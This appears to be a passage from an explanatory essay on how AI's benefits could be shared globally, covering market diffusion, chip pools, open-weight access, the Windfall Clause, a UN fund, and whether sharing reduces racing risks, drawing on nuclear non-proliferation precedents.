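Markets may also spread most of the benefits without any special effort. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus found that producers kept only a tiny fraction of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got most of the rest. Innovators captured about 2.2% of the total, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. If AI follows this pattern, its developers will keep about $2 of every $100 of benefit it creates.

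That is good evidence that private ownership doesn't stop other people from benefiting. But the estimate covers American businesses and doesn't measure benefits to people too poor to buy their products. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that markets have already spread consumer AI quickly. They doubt that markets alone can reach everyone, because many places lack the necessary infrastructure and companies have less reason to design products for poor customers. AI could also produce larger monopoly profits than earlier technologies did.

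### Should citizens come first?

Citizens pay taxes and obey their country's laws, and they expect their government to look after them in return. If AI put millions of Americans out of work, they could reasonably object to their government spending its AI revenue on clinics in Kenya. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that states have strong duties to their own residents, but say little about how to weigh these against duties to foreigners.

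A government can put its own citizens first and still have reason to help foreigners. Suppose it counts its citizens' wellbeing ten times as heavily as anyone else's. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, $1,000 does about 35 times as much for a foreigner living on $1,000 a year as for a citizen living on $50,000, so the government should still give the money to the foreigner. This won't persuade people who see the duty to citizens as a promise, since we don't usually break promises whenever a stranger would gain more.

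But a promise to citizens doesn't entitle a government to endanger other people, so the objection is weakest where AI exposes foreigners to serious risk, as in Bostrom and colleagues' example of the girl in Azerbaijan. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention compensation for risk as a further argument for sharing, but don't develop it. The objection also applies much less to AI companies, which have customers and shareholders in many countries.

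### Would cash be better than technology?

A poor family can spend cash on medicine, a new roof or a phone, and usually knows which it needs most. An AI assistant is useless to a family without electricity. Companies may also prefer to give away their own products because doing so helps them win future customers.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology can have advantages over money. Foreign aid often comes with conditions that serve the donor, and reforming institutions can take decades. Mobile phones, by contrast, have helped people in low-income countries earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies. They also point out that rich countries aren't transferring enough money to make life chances fair, so people who control technology may have to act anyway.

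Their criticism of foreign aid applies less well to unconditional cash given directly to households. But the central claim doesn't depend on technology being better than cash. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count a share of AI's financial returns as a material benefit, so a government could satisfy the claim by taxing AI companies and sending the money to poor people.

### Benefits without a say

If a company automated most of the world's work and paid everyone a generous income, everyone would benefit materially, but nobody outside the company could decide what the AI did or whether the payments continued. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to a say in such decisions as separate from the claim to benefit, and think it is probably valid too.

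Some philosophers think having a say in economic decisions matters more than income. In *Two Pictures of Justice*, Forst criticises the common comparison of justice to a mother dividing a cake, because it leads people to argue about the size of the slices and rarely ask how the cake was made or who gets to divide it. For Forst, the main victims of injustice are people who don't count when others decide how to produce and distribute goods. Forst also warns that if people are poor because others exploited them, calling their share "aid" makes what they are owed look like generosity.

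The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Forst quotes, thinks this puts too much weight on procedure. She imagines a cook who tells her guests that the pasta must be good because it was made with the best machine on the market. A fair vote can likewise leave people hungry, and a starving person may reasonably want food before a say in decisions.

Having a say in how AI is governed can also help countries protect their share of the benefits. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, notes that Europeans learned they could lose access overnight when the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models. Poorer countries would have even less power to object. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, worry that sharing AI's benefits will make these countries dependent on the United States or China. They compare AI to medical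 research, where poorer countries have often provided genetic resources without getting a fair share of the resulting products. They want these countries to seek bargaining power, such as India's importance as a market for AI companies.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that money gives recipients the most flexibility, but may not satisfy countries that want to control their own future and take part in developing AI.

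*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) explains why wider access is a poor substitute for democratic control. It distinguishes four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, develop it, profit from it or govern it. The paper gives priority to governing because people might sensibly choose to restrict the other three. For example, an AI tool that discovers drugs could also help someone design chemical weapons, so voters might want only a few licensed researchers to use it but still want everyone to have the medicines.

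Democratic control can conflict with sharing AI's benefits. American voters might decide to keep all of AI's profits in the United States, and the rest of the world would have no vote on this. Seger and colleagues' reasoning therefore supports giving a say to everyone AI affects, wherever they live.

Asking for people's opinions isn't enough to give them a say. *The urban right to AI* (2026) draws on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which ranks schemes by how much power they give citizens. User surveys and one-off consultations rank no higher than the middle if companies can ignore the results. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly argues that communities should be able to set AI's priorities and limits, although it accepts that technical oversight may restrict participation in areas such as healthcare.

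Letting every government join an international negotiation wouldn't necessarily give people a say either, since a dictator could speak for a country without consulting its citizens. Seger and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group of people by lottery, perhaps from the whole world, and giving them access to experts. Such a group could speak for people whose own governments ignore them, but its decisions would bind an AI company only if the company had agreed to follow them or a government forced it to.

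## How could AI's benefits be shared?

People who accept a duty to share AI's benefits still have to decide what to share. A poor country could receive computer chips, cheap access to a chatbot or cash, and each would help different people. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, which Dennis, Manning and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three routes:

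| What to share | Who could run it | What recipients gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training | Groups of countries, development banks, cloud companies | AI suited to local needs, and some independence | Each resource is of little use without the others |
| Access to finished systems | AI companies, with or without government subsidies | Immediate use, without the cost of development | Whoever provides access may be able to withdraw it |
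| Money from AI | AI companies, tax authorities or a global fund | Freedom to buy what they need most | Companies and voters have little reason to pay |

The choice also depends on the giver's aims. An aid agency that wants to reduce poverty may prefer to give cash. But a great power competing for allies has a reason to offer its own companies' products, because countries that build their hospitals and schools around American or Chinese AI will find it costly to switch.

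### Will markets spread AI anyway?

Efforts to share AI would be a waste of money if companies would spread it just as quickly without them. Software spreads more easily than earlier technologies such as electricity. By 2024 people in over 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and Meta put the total at a billion in March 2025. (There are fewer users than downloads, because one developer may download a model many times.) The main chatbots also have free versions in most countries, and most people don't need to build an AI model to benefit from one.

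Price is a bigger obstacle to heavy use. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Businesses usually pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Having a leading Claude model read a million tokens and write another million cost about $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

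But these prices were falling quickly. Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading AI company charged less in poorer countries, although Netflix and Microsoft did. In August 2025, OpenAI began selling a basic plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month. No treaty or subsidy was involved; OpenAI did this because India is an enormous market.

Even so, Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South. Lower prices can close only part of this gap. More than 600 million people have no electricity at home, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Around 90% of people in Europe and the Americas are online, compared with 37% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023. One study of the region found that 47% of city residents had internet access, but only 12% of rural residents.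 Women in the region were also 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet.

People who can get online may find that AI works badly in their language. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) cites a November 2026 brief in which a UN-backed scientific panel found that models still perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. Companies have little reason to fix this for languages with few paying customers. Some users also lack the skills to benefit much from AI or to notice when it is wrong.

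The market objection is therefore strong for chatbots in Indian cities, where governments have good reason not to subsidise subscriptions that companies would soon make cheap anyway. It is weak for villages without electricity. Public money would probably achieve more by paying for power, internet connections and data in neglected languages. Dennis and colleagues similarly think donors can immediately start funding digital infrastructure and applications for health or farming, because these carry little risk.

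### Sharing the means of building AI

Countries could jointly pay for a computing centre, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN, and let researchers apply for time on it. Alternatively, a donor could pay for developers in poor countries to rent chips from a cloud company. The developers would not have to buy hardware that soon becomes outdated, and the donor could adjust the amount as their needs changed.

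Political interest in shared centres has grown recently. In November 2026 the UN and Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union already fund public computing for researchers, but this mostly helps people in rich countries.

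With a regional pool, a Kenyan team could adapt an existing model to recognise local crop diseases, and a university could check whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in Swahili. The pool could not compete with the leading companies. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and Google spent about $191 million on Gemini Ultra. Dennis and colleagues expected a single training run to cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Making advanced chips is even less realistic for most countries, though some could package chips or run data centres.

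Countries also need people who know how to use the chips, and skilled people often move abroad. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India still worked there. People who complete a training programme could therefore leave to work for companies in California unless there are good jobs at home. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have promised an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, which might create some of those jobs.

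Data is easier to share because copying it costs almost nothing. For a project called Aya, the Canadian company Cohere collected text in dozens of neglected languages and let anyone use it. A "data trust" could also earn money for the people who supply data by licensing their text or images to AI developers in return for part of the revenue from the developers' products.

If scarce chips go to less experienced developers, the leading companies may take longer to produce, for example, a new medicine, and the delay could hurt everyone, including the people the policy was meant to help. This is a serious objection to dividing the world's chips equally, but a weaker one to creating a few regional pools, which would be tiny compared with what the largest companies buy. Wider access to computing power could also help people build dangerous systems.

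### COVAX and the problem of scarcity

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments tried to pool scarce vaccines on a large scale through COVAX, which the World Health Organization ran with Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. COVAX collected money from many countries to buy vaccines and share them out. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion.

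COVAX had trouble getting doses as well as money. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often before COVAX could. In spring 2021, India, where COVAX's largest supplier made its vaccines, held back exports to deal with an outbreak at home. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories. The World Health Organization and its partners estimated that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries, but many doses arrived after people in rich countries had already had two or three.

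A pool of AI chips could easily run into the same problem. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them. A government that controls either company's exports could cut off the pool, as India cut off COVAX. The pool would be safer if it bought chips before a shortage and kept them in several countries.

Scarcity is less of a problem for AI than it was for vaccines, because a chip can serve thousands of people in turn, while a dose can protect only one. Models are non-rival, so once a developer releases one, countries need to compete only for the chips to run it.

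### Sharing finished systems

Giving people access to existing AI systems is usually quicker than helping them build their own. Companies can charge less in poor countries, and governments can pay part of the price, as aid donors already do for vaccines through Gavi. If prices differ between countries, users in rich countries may disguise their location to get the cheaper rate.

Rich countries lend poorer ones money to buy products from the lending country's companies. But the US export bank approved less than $8 million of such finance for AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Another option is an advance market commitment, in which donors promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. For example, a donor could promise to pay for a reliable AI tutor in Hausa, and would owe nothing if nobody built one.

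So far, companies have mostly offered training and free credits. At a UN summit in September 2024, Google announced a $120 million fund for AI education in local languages, as The Decoder reported. Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap* lists other offers, including Amazon's $10 million in cloud credits and Anthropic's $1 million in access to Claude. These sums are very small for such large companies, and credits cost a company less than their face value.

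Open-weight models offer a more lasting form of access. Developers can adapt them without asking permission, and India's national AI programme relies on them for this reason. Fortune's *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025) describes a philanthropy-backed $400 million foundation for public-interest AI that planned to fund open-source projects and small models for specific uses. Small models need less computing power, so they suit places where chips and electricity are expensive. But people who want to cause harm can also adapt open-weight models without permission.

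*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a UN University study, examined how AI fits the UN-backed standard for "digital public goods". These are open software, data and content that meet rules on privacy and harm and help countries develop. No AI system had yet been formally recognised under the standard. Even when a model is free and openly licensed, people may not have the computers, data or expertise to use it.

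The lack of recognised systems is partly due to the standard, which suits ordinary software better than AI. Developers can learn most of what they need to know about an ordinary program from its code. An AI system also depends on its trained parameters and training data, and publishing that data could expose private medical records or make misuse easier. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore treat openness as a matter of degree. They also want funders to provide computing power, help countries test models locally, and check what a system has achieved before renewing its funding. A system's results seem a better test than its licence, since millions of people already benefit from open models that no one has certified.

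### When access can be withdrawn

A country that uses a model on a company's computers gets regular improvements and needs no chips of its own, but the company or its government can cut off access, as the 2026 US order restricting some of Anthropic's models showed. Riso writes that the US government cited security concerns, amid wider disputes over the safeguards on advanced AI. Riso doesn't give the order's terms or say whether it still applies, so it is hard to tell how much foreign users lost.

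The episode is still a problem for plans to share AI through company pledges. Suppose a company promises free access to every clinic in Ghana, and doctors come to depend on it. If the US government then restricts the model, the company can't keep even a sincere promise. A health ministry could keep an open-weight model as a backup, even a weaker one, because nobody can withdraw a copy it already has.

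Governments may also want to cut off access themselves. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said the terms of any AI sale should let the buying country shut off its access to a model in an emergency. A small country would find it hard to win such terms alone, but a group of countries buying access together might manage it. They could also ask for several months' notice before a supplier withdraws.

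### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose the best-known plan for sharing AI's profits in *The Windfall Clause*. AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits before they earn them. They define a windfall as a yearly pre-tax profit of at least about 1% of the world's economic output. They found no company that had ever earned this much.

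Small payments would begin at 0.1% of world output. This would give the company practice at paying, and make it harder to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding. The illustrative rates work like income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit within its band:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that profit to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
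| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion:

- On the first $100 billion, it owes nothing.
- On the next $900 billion, it owes 1%, or $9 billion.
- On the last $1 trillion, it owes 20%, or $200 billion.

The total is $209 billion, about 10% of the company's profit. If the poorest billion people shared this equally, each would get $209 a year, which would raise the income of someone living on $1,000 by about a fifth.

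In 2018 Apple earned about 0.06% of world output. The most profitable technology companies now earn more than $100 billion a year before tax, roughly the level at which payments under the clause would begin. They would still owe very little, because the clause is meant for profits many times larger.

American company directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might object to giving away $209 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge such decisions by what the directors knew at the time. When a windfall is very unlikely, promising to share it costs little and may earn the company goodwill. They compare the promise to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually produced a gain of over $5 billion but were a reasonable reward when the company was small.

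In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) estimate what the promise would cost a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it succeeded, the company would owe $488 billion a year, but they value the promise today at only $649 million. By their estimate, that is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They discount by taking 10% off for each year, whereas the usual formula for a 10% discount rate gives a value of about $1.1 billion.

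The legal argument gets weaker as a company's prospects improve. If the chance of a windfall were 20% rather than 1%, the promise's expected cost would be 20 times as high, and shareholders would have a much better case against it. Companies therefore need to sign early, while a windfall still seems far-fetched, but few people will press them to sign then.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that even if a company signed the clause, a court might not order it to do what it promised. The paper suggests that companies promise a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to enforce a promise of something the other side can't buy elsewhere.

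Investors might also avoid companies that sign the clause. In a discussion of *FHI Report*, a summary of the proposal, one critic calculates that a 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation would cut a 20% return to 5%. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. At the lower donation rate of 20%, the return would be 11%, still a substantial reduction for a risky investment. The summary's author accepts that the clause would discourage some innovation but thinks its benefits probably outweigh this.

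*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the further worry that the clause would give a company's managers more power at the expense of its shareholders. An independent body could distribute the money instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the public elect some of its members. But they also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. Getting companies to sign might not be worth giving them that influence if sharing the benefits is partly meant to prevent concentrated power.

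OpenAI once had something similar to a windfall clause. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In early 2025, no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to give away profits above a set level. OpenAI dropped its cap in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company's shares. The non-profit announced it would spend $25 billion, initially on health and protecting society from AI's risks.

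OpenAI's new arrangement gives the non-profit a share of ordinary profits, which the old one might never have done. But if OpenAI ever earns a windfall, the non-profit will be entitled to about a quarter of it, whereas before it could have received nearly everything above the limit on investors' returns. The change also suggests that a company may abandon a promise about distant profits once it needs to attract investors, unless outsiders can enforce the promise.

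### Taxes, aid and a global fund

Governments could tax AI profits and spend the money abroad. A tax doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but voters may want to keep the revenue at home. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because the contract can require payments to people in other countries.

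A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends around the world. The dividends would be largest if AI companies became extremely profitable, which might be when the most people had lost their jobs. Somebody would have to fund the purchase, though, and the shares could lose value if the AI boom ended.

The UN's main proposal is more modest. The UN's *Objective 5.9* records that in 2024 its members asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure. In a February 2026 speech, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. The fund would help developing countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power. Guterres noted that the target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

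Low- and middle-income countries have more than 6 billion people, so the fund's $3 billion comes to less than 50 cents per person. That couldn't pay for everyone's AI use or for training a series of frontier models, but it could pay for things that many people share, such as regional chip pools, teacher training and tests in local languages.

Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes several ways to raise the money. The fund could issue bonds, spend the proceeds immediately and repay investors from later donations. Creditors could cancel part of a country's debt if it spent the savings on AI skills and infrastructure. Development banks could share the cost of projects. Since all of this is voluntary, each donor can still decline to contribute and rely on others to pay.

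The fund might pay grants only when countries meet agreed targets. This would discourage waste, but the countries that need the money most, those with few engineers and frequent power cuts, would find the targets hardest to meet. A fairer scheme would pay for the basics first and attach targets to later grants.

In late November 2026, a few weeks before the end of Guterres's term, the fund was still only a proposal. Donors have been funding smaller programmes of their own. *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026) reports one such pledge, worth $85 million. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are also starting a joint programme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in five countries. Separate programmes can start sooner than a global fund, but they let donors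 choose which countries to help, so a country with few powerful allies may get nothing.

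## Would sharing the benefits make AI safer?

Rich countries may also have a selfish reason to share AI's benefits, because sharing could reduce the danger to everyone. A country that expects to do well even if it loses the race for advanced AI has less reason to take risks to win. Governments might join safety agreements to get the benefits, and wider access would spread tools that protect people from cyberattacks and disease. Sharing could also stop a few companies or states from gaining too much power. But it might help criminals, bring more competitors into the race, or leave poor countries dependent on their suppliers.

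### Making it less painful to lose

In the race model described earlier, teams take more precautions when they mind losing less. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize is one way to achieve this. Suppose two equally capable countries are competing to build a powerful AI that is worth 100 points to whoever finishes first. Each can be careful or rush:

- If both are careful, the AI is safe and each has an even chance of winning.
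- If only one rushes, it wins, but there is a 40% chance that its AI causes a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing.
- If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is again 40%.

Now suppose they sign a contract that gives the loser 20% of the prize. On average, a country can expect these points:

| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | No sharing | Loser gets 20% |
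|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 |
| Rush | Careful | 60 | 48 |
| Careful | Rush | 0 | 12 |
| Rush | Rush | 30 | 30 |

Without sharing, each country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore rush and expect 30 points each, although they would get 50 each if both were careful. With the contract, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. Any share above one-sixth has this effect.

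The contract can still fail:

- A country that expects its rival to rush will rush as well, because 30 points is better than 12. Being careful is the best choice regardless of the rival only if the loser gets at least half.
- The winner might refuse to pay. If the promised share is 20%, both countries must think there is at least an 83% chance that the winner will keep its word.
- Governments may think rushing is fairly safe. If they put the chance of disaster at 10%, the loser's share has to be at least 44%.
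- Some of the prize may be impossible to share. If 90 of the 100 points come from military superiority, giving the loser all of the other 10 is not enough.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a version of the Windfall Clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner's donation narrows the gap between winning and losing because the loser also values the causes that receive the money. Suppose the leading company is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale and thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as a disaster. Without a pledge, it chooses a safety level of 40%. If companies value a donated dollar at 70 cents, a pledge to donate 68% of the prize makes complete safety the leader's best choice. Its expected payoff doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, where 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

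But if companies valued a donated dollar at less than about 29 cents, no pledge would benefit this leader. A company so far ahead that it is already completely safe would also gain nothing from signing. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company gives up profits while a rival keeps its own. They find that companies usually have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

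Sharing the benefits of AI may make it much safer by giving companies less reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a prize as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If finishing early no longer improved a company's chance of winning the prize, they would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12%. Gan doesn't model sharing directly, but splitting the prize equally would change the companies' incentives in the same way. Splitting half of it equally, with the rest still going to the winner, would lower the risk to 49%.

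These figures come from an illustrative scenario that starts with a 75% risk, so they are not forecasts. Sharing also isn't the only remedy in this scenario. If each company took full account of the danger it created, and not just its own part of the loss, the risk would fall to 33% even with the prize unchanged. Strict liability might have some of this effect for accidents small enough for a company to pay for.

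### Will the loser believe the promise?

The winner of a race to develop AI may become so powerful that nobody can make it keep a promise to share the benefits. Its rivals have to decide whether to trust that promise much earlier, before the race is decided.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a similar promise by the United States never to use a huge lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. One obstacle is that AI could make today's penalties too small to matter. The government might agree to forfeit $100 billion if it broke its word, but that sum could be trivial if AI had made the economy many times larger. New leaders may also take over, and the same leaders may want different things once they have more power. And voters are unlikely to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if their own country gains from it.

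The promise doesn't have to be fully credible, though. A rival may doubt that such a lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. A modest increase in trust could then be enough to keep the rival from starting a war out of fear. Patell and Guest add that the rival may only need to trust the promise until it catches up.

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) suggests building trust through small, reversible steps. For example, China could pause its most advanced AI work without dismantling the programme, and restart if the United States stopped sharing the benefits. Each side could also deposit something valuable with a neutral party, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. Justen warns that all such methods may stop working when one country is close to overwhelming superiority, so sharing has to begin well before then.

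It may also matter whether the leader pays in money or technology. In Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a leading country wants a lagging one to stop its own research, and can compensate it in three ways:

- If the leader makes regular cash payments, its technical lead keeps growing. Eventually the laggard can't catch up, and the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard may foresee this and refuse the deal from the start.
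- If the leader makes one large payment, the laggard can take the money and resume its research.
- If the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, the gap stays the same. The laggard could always rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

Cash can still work in some versions of the model, such as when discoveries are rare, and sharing technology can fail. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two discoveries behind, both countries accept. If it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little threat to keep sharing. But if accidents are severe enough, the leader may share even with a rival that is hopelessly far behind, to stop it from doing dangerous research.

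Each country must also notice cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a hypothetical pause between the United States and China, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. Evenly matched countries have less time to react to secret research than a leader and a distant follower would, so they need faster and better inspections. Stafford and Trager find that some deals can survive even if one side can't monitor the other, especially when secret research is expensive and likely to cause an accident that reveals it.

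These results create a dilemma. A promise to share technology can be more believable than a promise of money because the technology leaves the recipient able to compete. But that ability could also make the technology dangerous if the agreement collapses.

### Rewards for joining safety agreements

A country that has no hope of winning the AI race can still weaken safety rules by letting reckless developers work on its territory. Reserving some benefits for countries that accept the rules would give such a country a reason to join. But this works only if membership is worth more than what the country could gain outside, outsiders can't get the same benefits elsewhere, and inspectors can tell who is keeping the rules.

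Advanced chips suit this purpose well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to check how countries regulate their leading developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed could import the best AI chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve just one to three companies, while each of the dual-use nuclear products that exporting countries have agreed to control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government that failed the inspection would therefore have few other sellers to turn to. It would be under less pressure if China sold good enough chips or if developers needed fewer of them.

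Justen points out that if countries expect payment for slowing their AI programmes, they may speed them up first to get a better price. Such payments would also do little for the poorest countries, which have no advanced programmes to slow. Many of these countries can't afford the regulators and inspectors that an agreement might require, so a scheme meant to spread benefits widely would have to pay for those too.

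### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Many countries without them objected that five powers would keep a permanent advantage while everyone else got nothing. The superpowers then revised the draft, and the final treaty promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. In return, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear activities.

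Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them and President Kennedy warned of a rapid increase. Stafford and Trager argue that the offer of civilian technology was essential to winning support for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They cite Gibbons's finding that the offer also persuaded some countries to join later, because most suppliers began to insist on the treaty's commitments after India's nuclear test in 1974. Other scholars doubt that the treaty was a trade, since the United States also shared nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside it. American and Soviet promises to defend their allies probably prevented some weapons programmes as well.

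Civilian nuclear help also seems to have spread the ability to build weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries receiving it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them, even when the help looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. The Rising Powers Initiative lists cases from a later book by Fuhrmann, including American help to Iran before its 1979 revolution, Soviet help to Libya, and exports to Iraq from France, Italy and Brazil.

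*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is more reassuring about countries with nuclear energy programmes. More than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in the 1950s. According to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan did so after starting an energy programme. Miller argues that energy programmes attract foreign monitoring and give governments more to lose from sanctions.

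However, the result is less reassuring if only countries with a power reactor running or under construction count as having an energy programme. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* reports that these countries are more than twice as likely as others to start a weapons programme in a given year. This doesn't prove that reactors cause weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to build a reactor.

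The two sides are partly compatible, because civilian nuclear help can make a bomb easier to build while also giving a government more to lose by building one. Stafford and Trager note that Fuhrmann also found NPT members less likely to start a weapons programme. Help therefore seems safest when it comes with inspections and the supplier can withdraw it. The supplier also has to remain important to its customers to keep its influence over them, and a Belfer Center policy brief warns that the United States has been losing that influence as its nuclear industry declines.

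The nuclear bargain is a reasonable guide to sharing AI chips but a poor one to sharing the most powerful AI models. Chips resemble reactors in that large numbers of them sit in buildings that inspectors can visit, and owners need new ones to keep up. But a supplier can stop sending fuel to a reactor and can't recall an open-weight model. It is also harder to separate a general-purpose model's medical knowledge from its knowledge of biological weapons than to separate a power station from a bomb.

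### Spreading defences without spreading weapons

Sharing some AI tools protects the giver as well as the recipient. If a poor country detects a new virus early, richer countries have more time to prepare. If a hospital repairs its software, criminals can't use its computers to attack others. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al.) gives a precedent from space: the United States shares tracking data even with China to prevent satellite collisions, because the debris would harm both countries.

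Sharing a tool of this kind improves safety only if it helps defenders more than attackers and recipients can act on the results. An early warning of an outbreak does little for a country without laboratories or vaccines, and a program that finds software flaws could help criminals if nobody fixes the flaws. Defensive technology can also destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Justen warns that better missile defences could weaken the fear of retaliation that deters each side from attacking.

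General-purpose models pose a greater risk of misuse than models that do only one job, including by governments that want to spy on their citizens. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from sharing them could outweigh the benefits. A supplier can reduce the danger by offering a single-purpose model, or a general model one to three generations behind its best. It can also monitor how people use the model, limit the model's speed, or cut off access. Most of these precautions require the supplier to keep control of the model.

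More developers can also mean more racing. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. As the number of companies grows, each has more rivals to beat and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which uses a different model, finds that a lagging country often avoids risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Giving it enough chips or technical knowledge to catch up could therefore end its caution.

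This is a good objection to helping more countries build the most advanced systems, but it hardly applies to most benefit sharing. Regional chip pools are too small to create a competitor to OpenAI. Money for clinics won't create one either, even if the clinics use some of it to buy AI.

Gan finds one case in which sharing the most advanced research would slow the race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead by rushing. They would slow to the pace they would choose together, taking 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. In practice, a company could delay publication to keep a head start, or hide its best ideas. Foreign rivals and people who want to cause harm could also use the published research.

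### Do recipients gain power or lose it?

Sharing prevents power from concentrating only if recipients get something they can use independently. A country that receives a monthly payment or a free chatbot may be better off but no more able to resist its supplier. Justen therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. Giving other countries a leading model would be power-sharing, and so would giving them a veto over how the model's owner uses it.

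Power also has to spread within countries. A dictator who receives an advanced model might become less dependent on the United States and more able to control his own citizens. Sharing the model with hospitals, universities and local companies would reduce this danger, although a dictator could still seize it from them.

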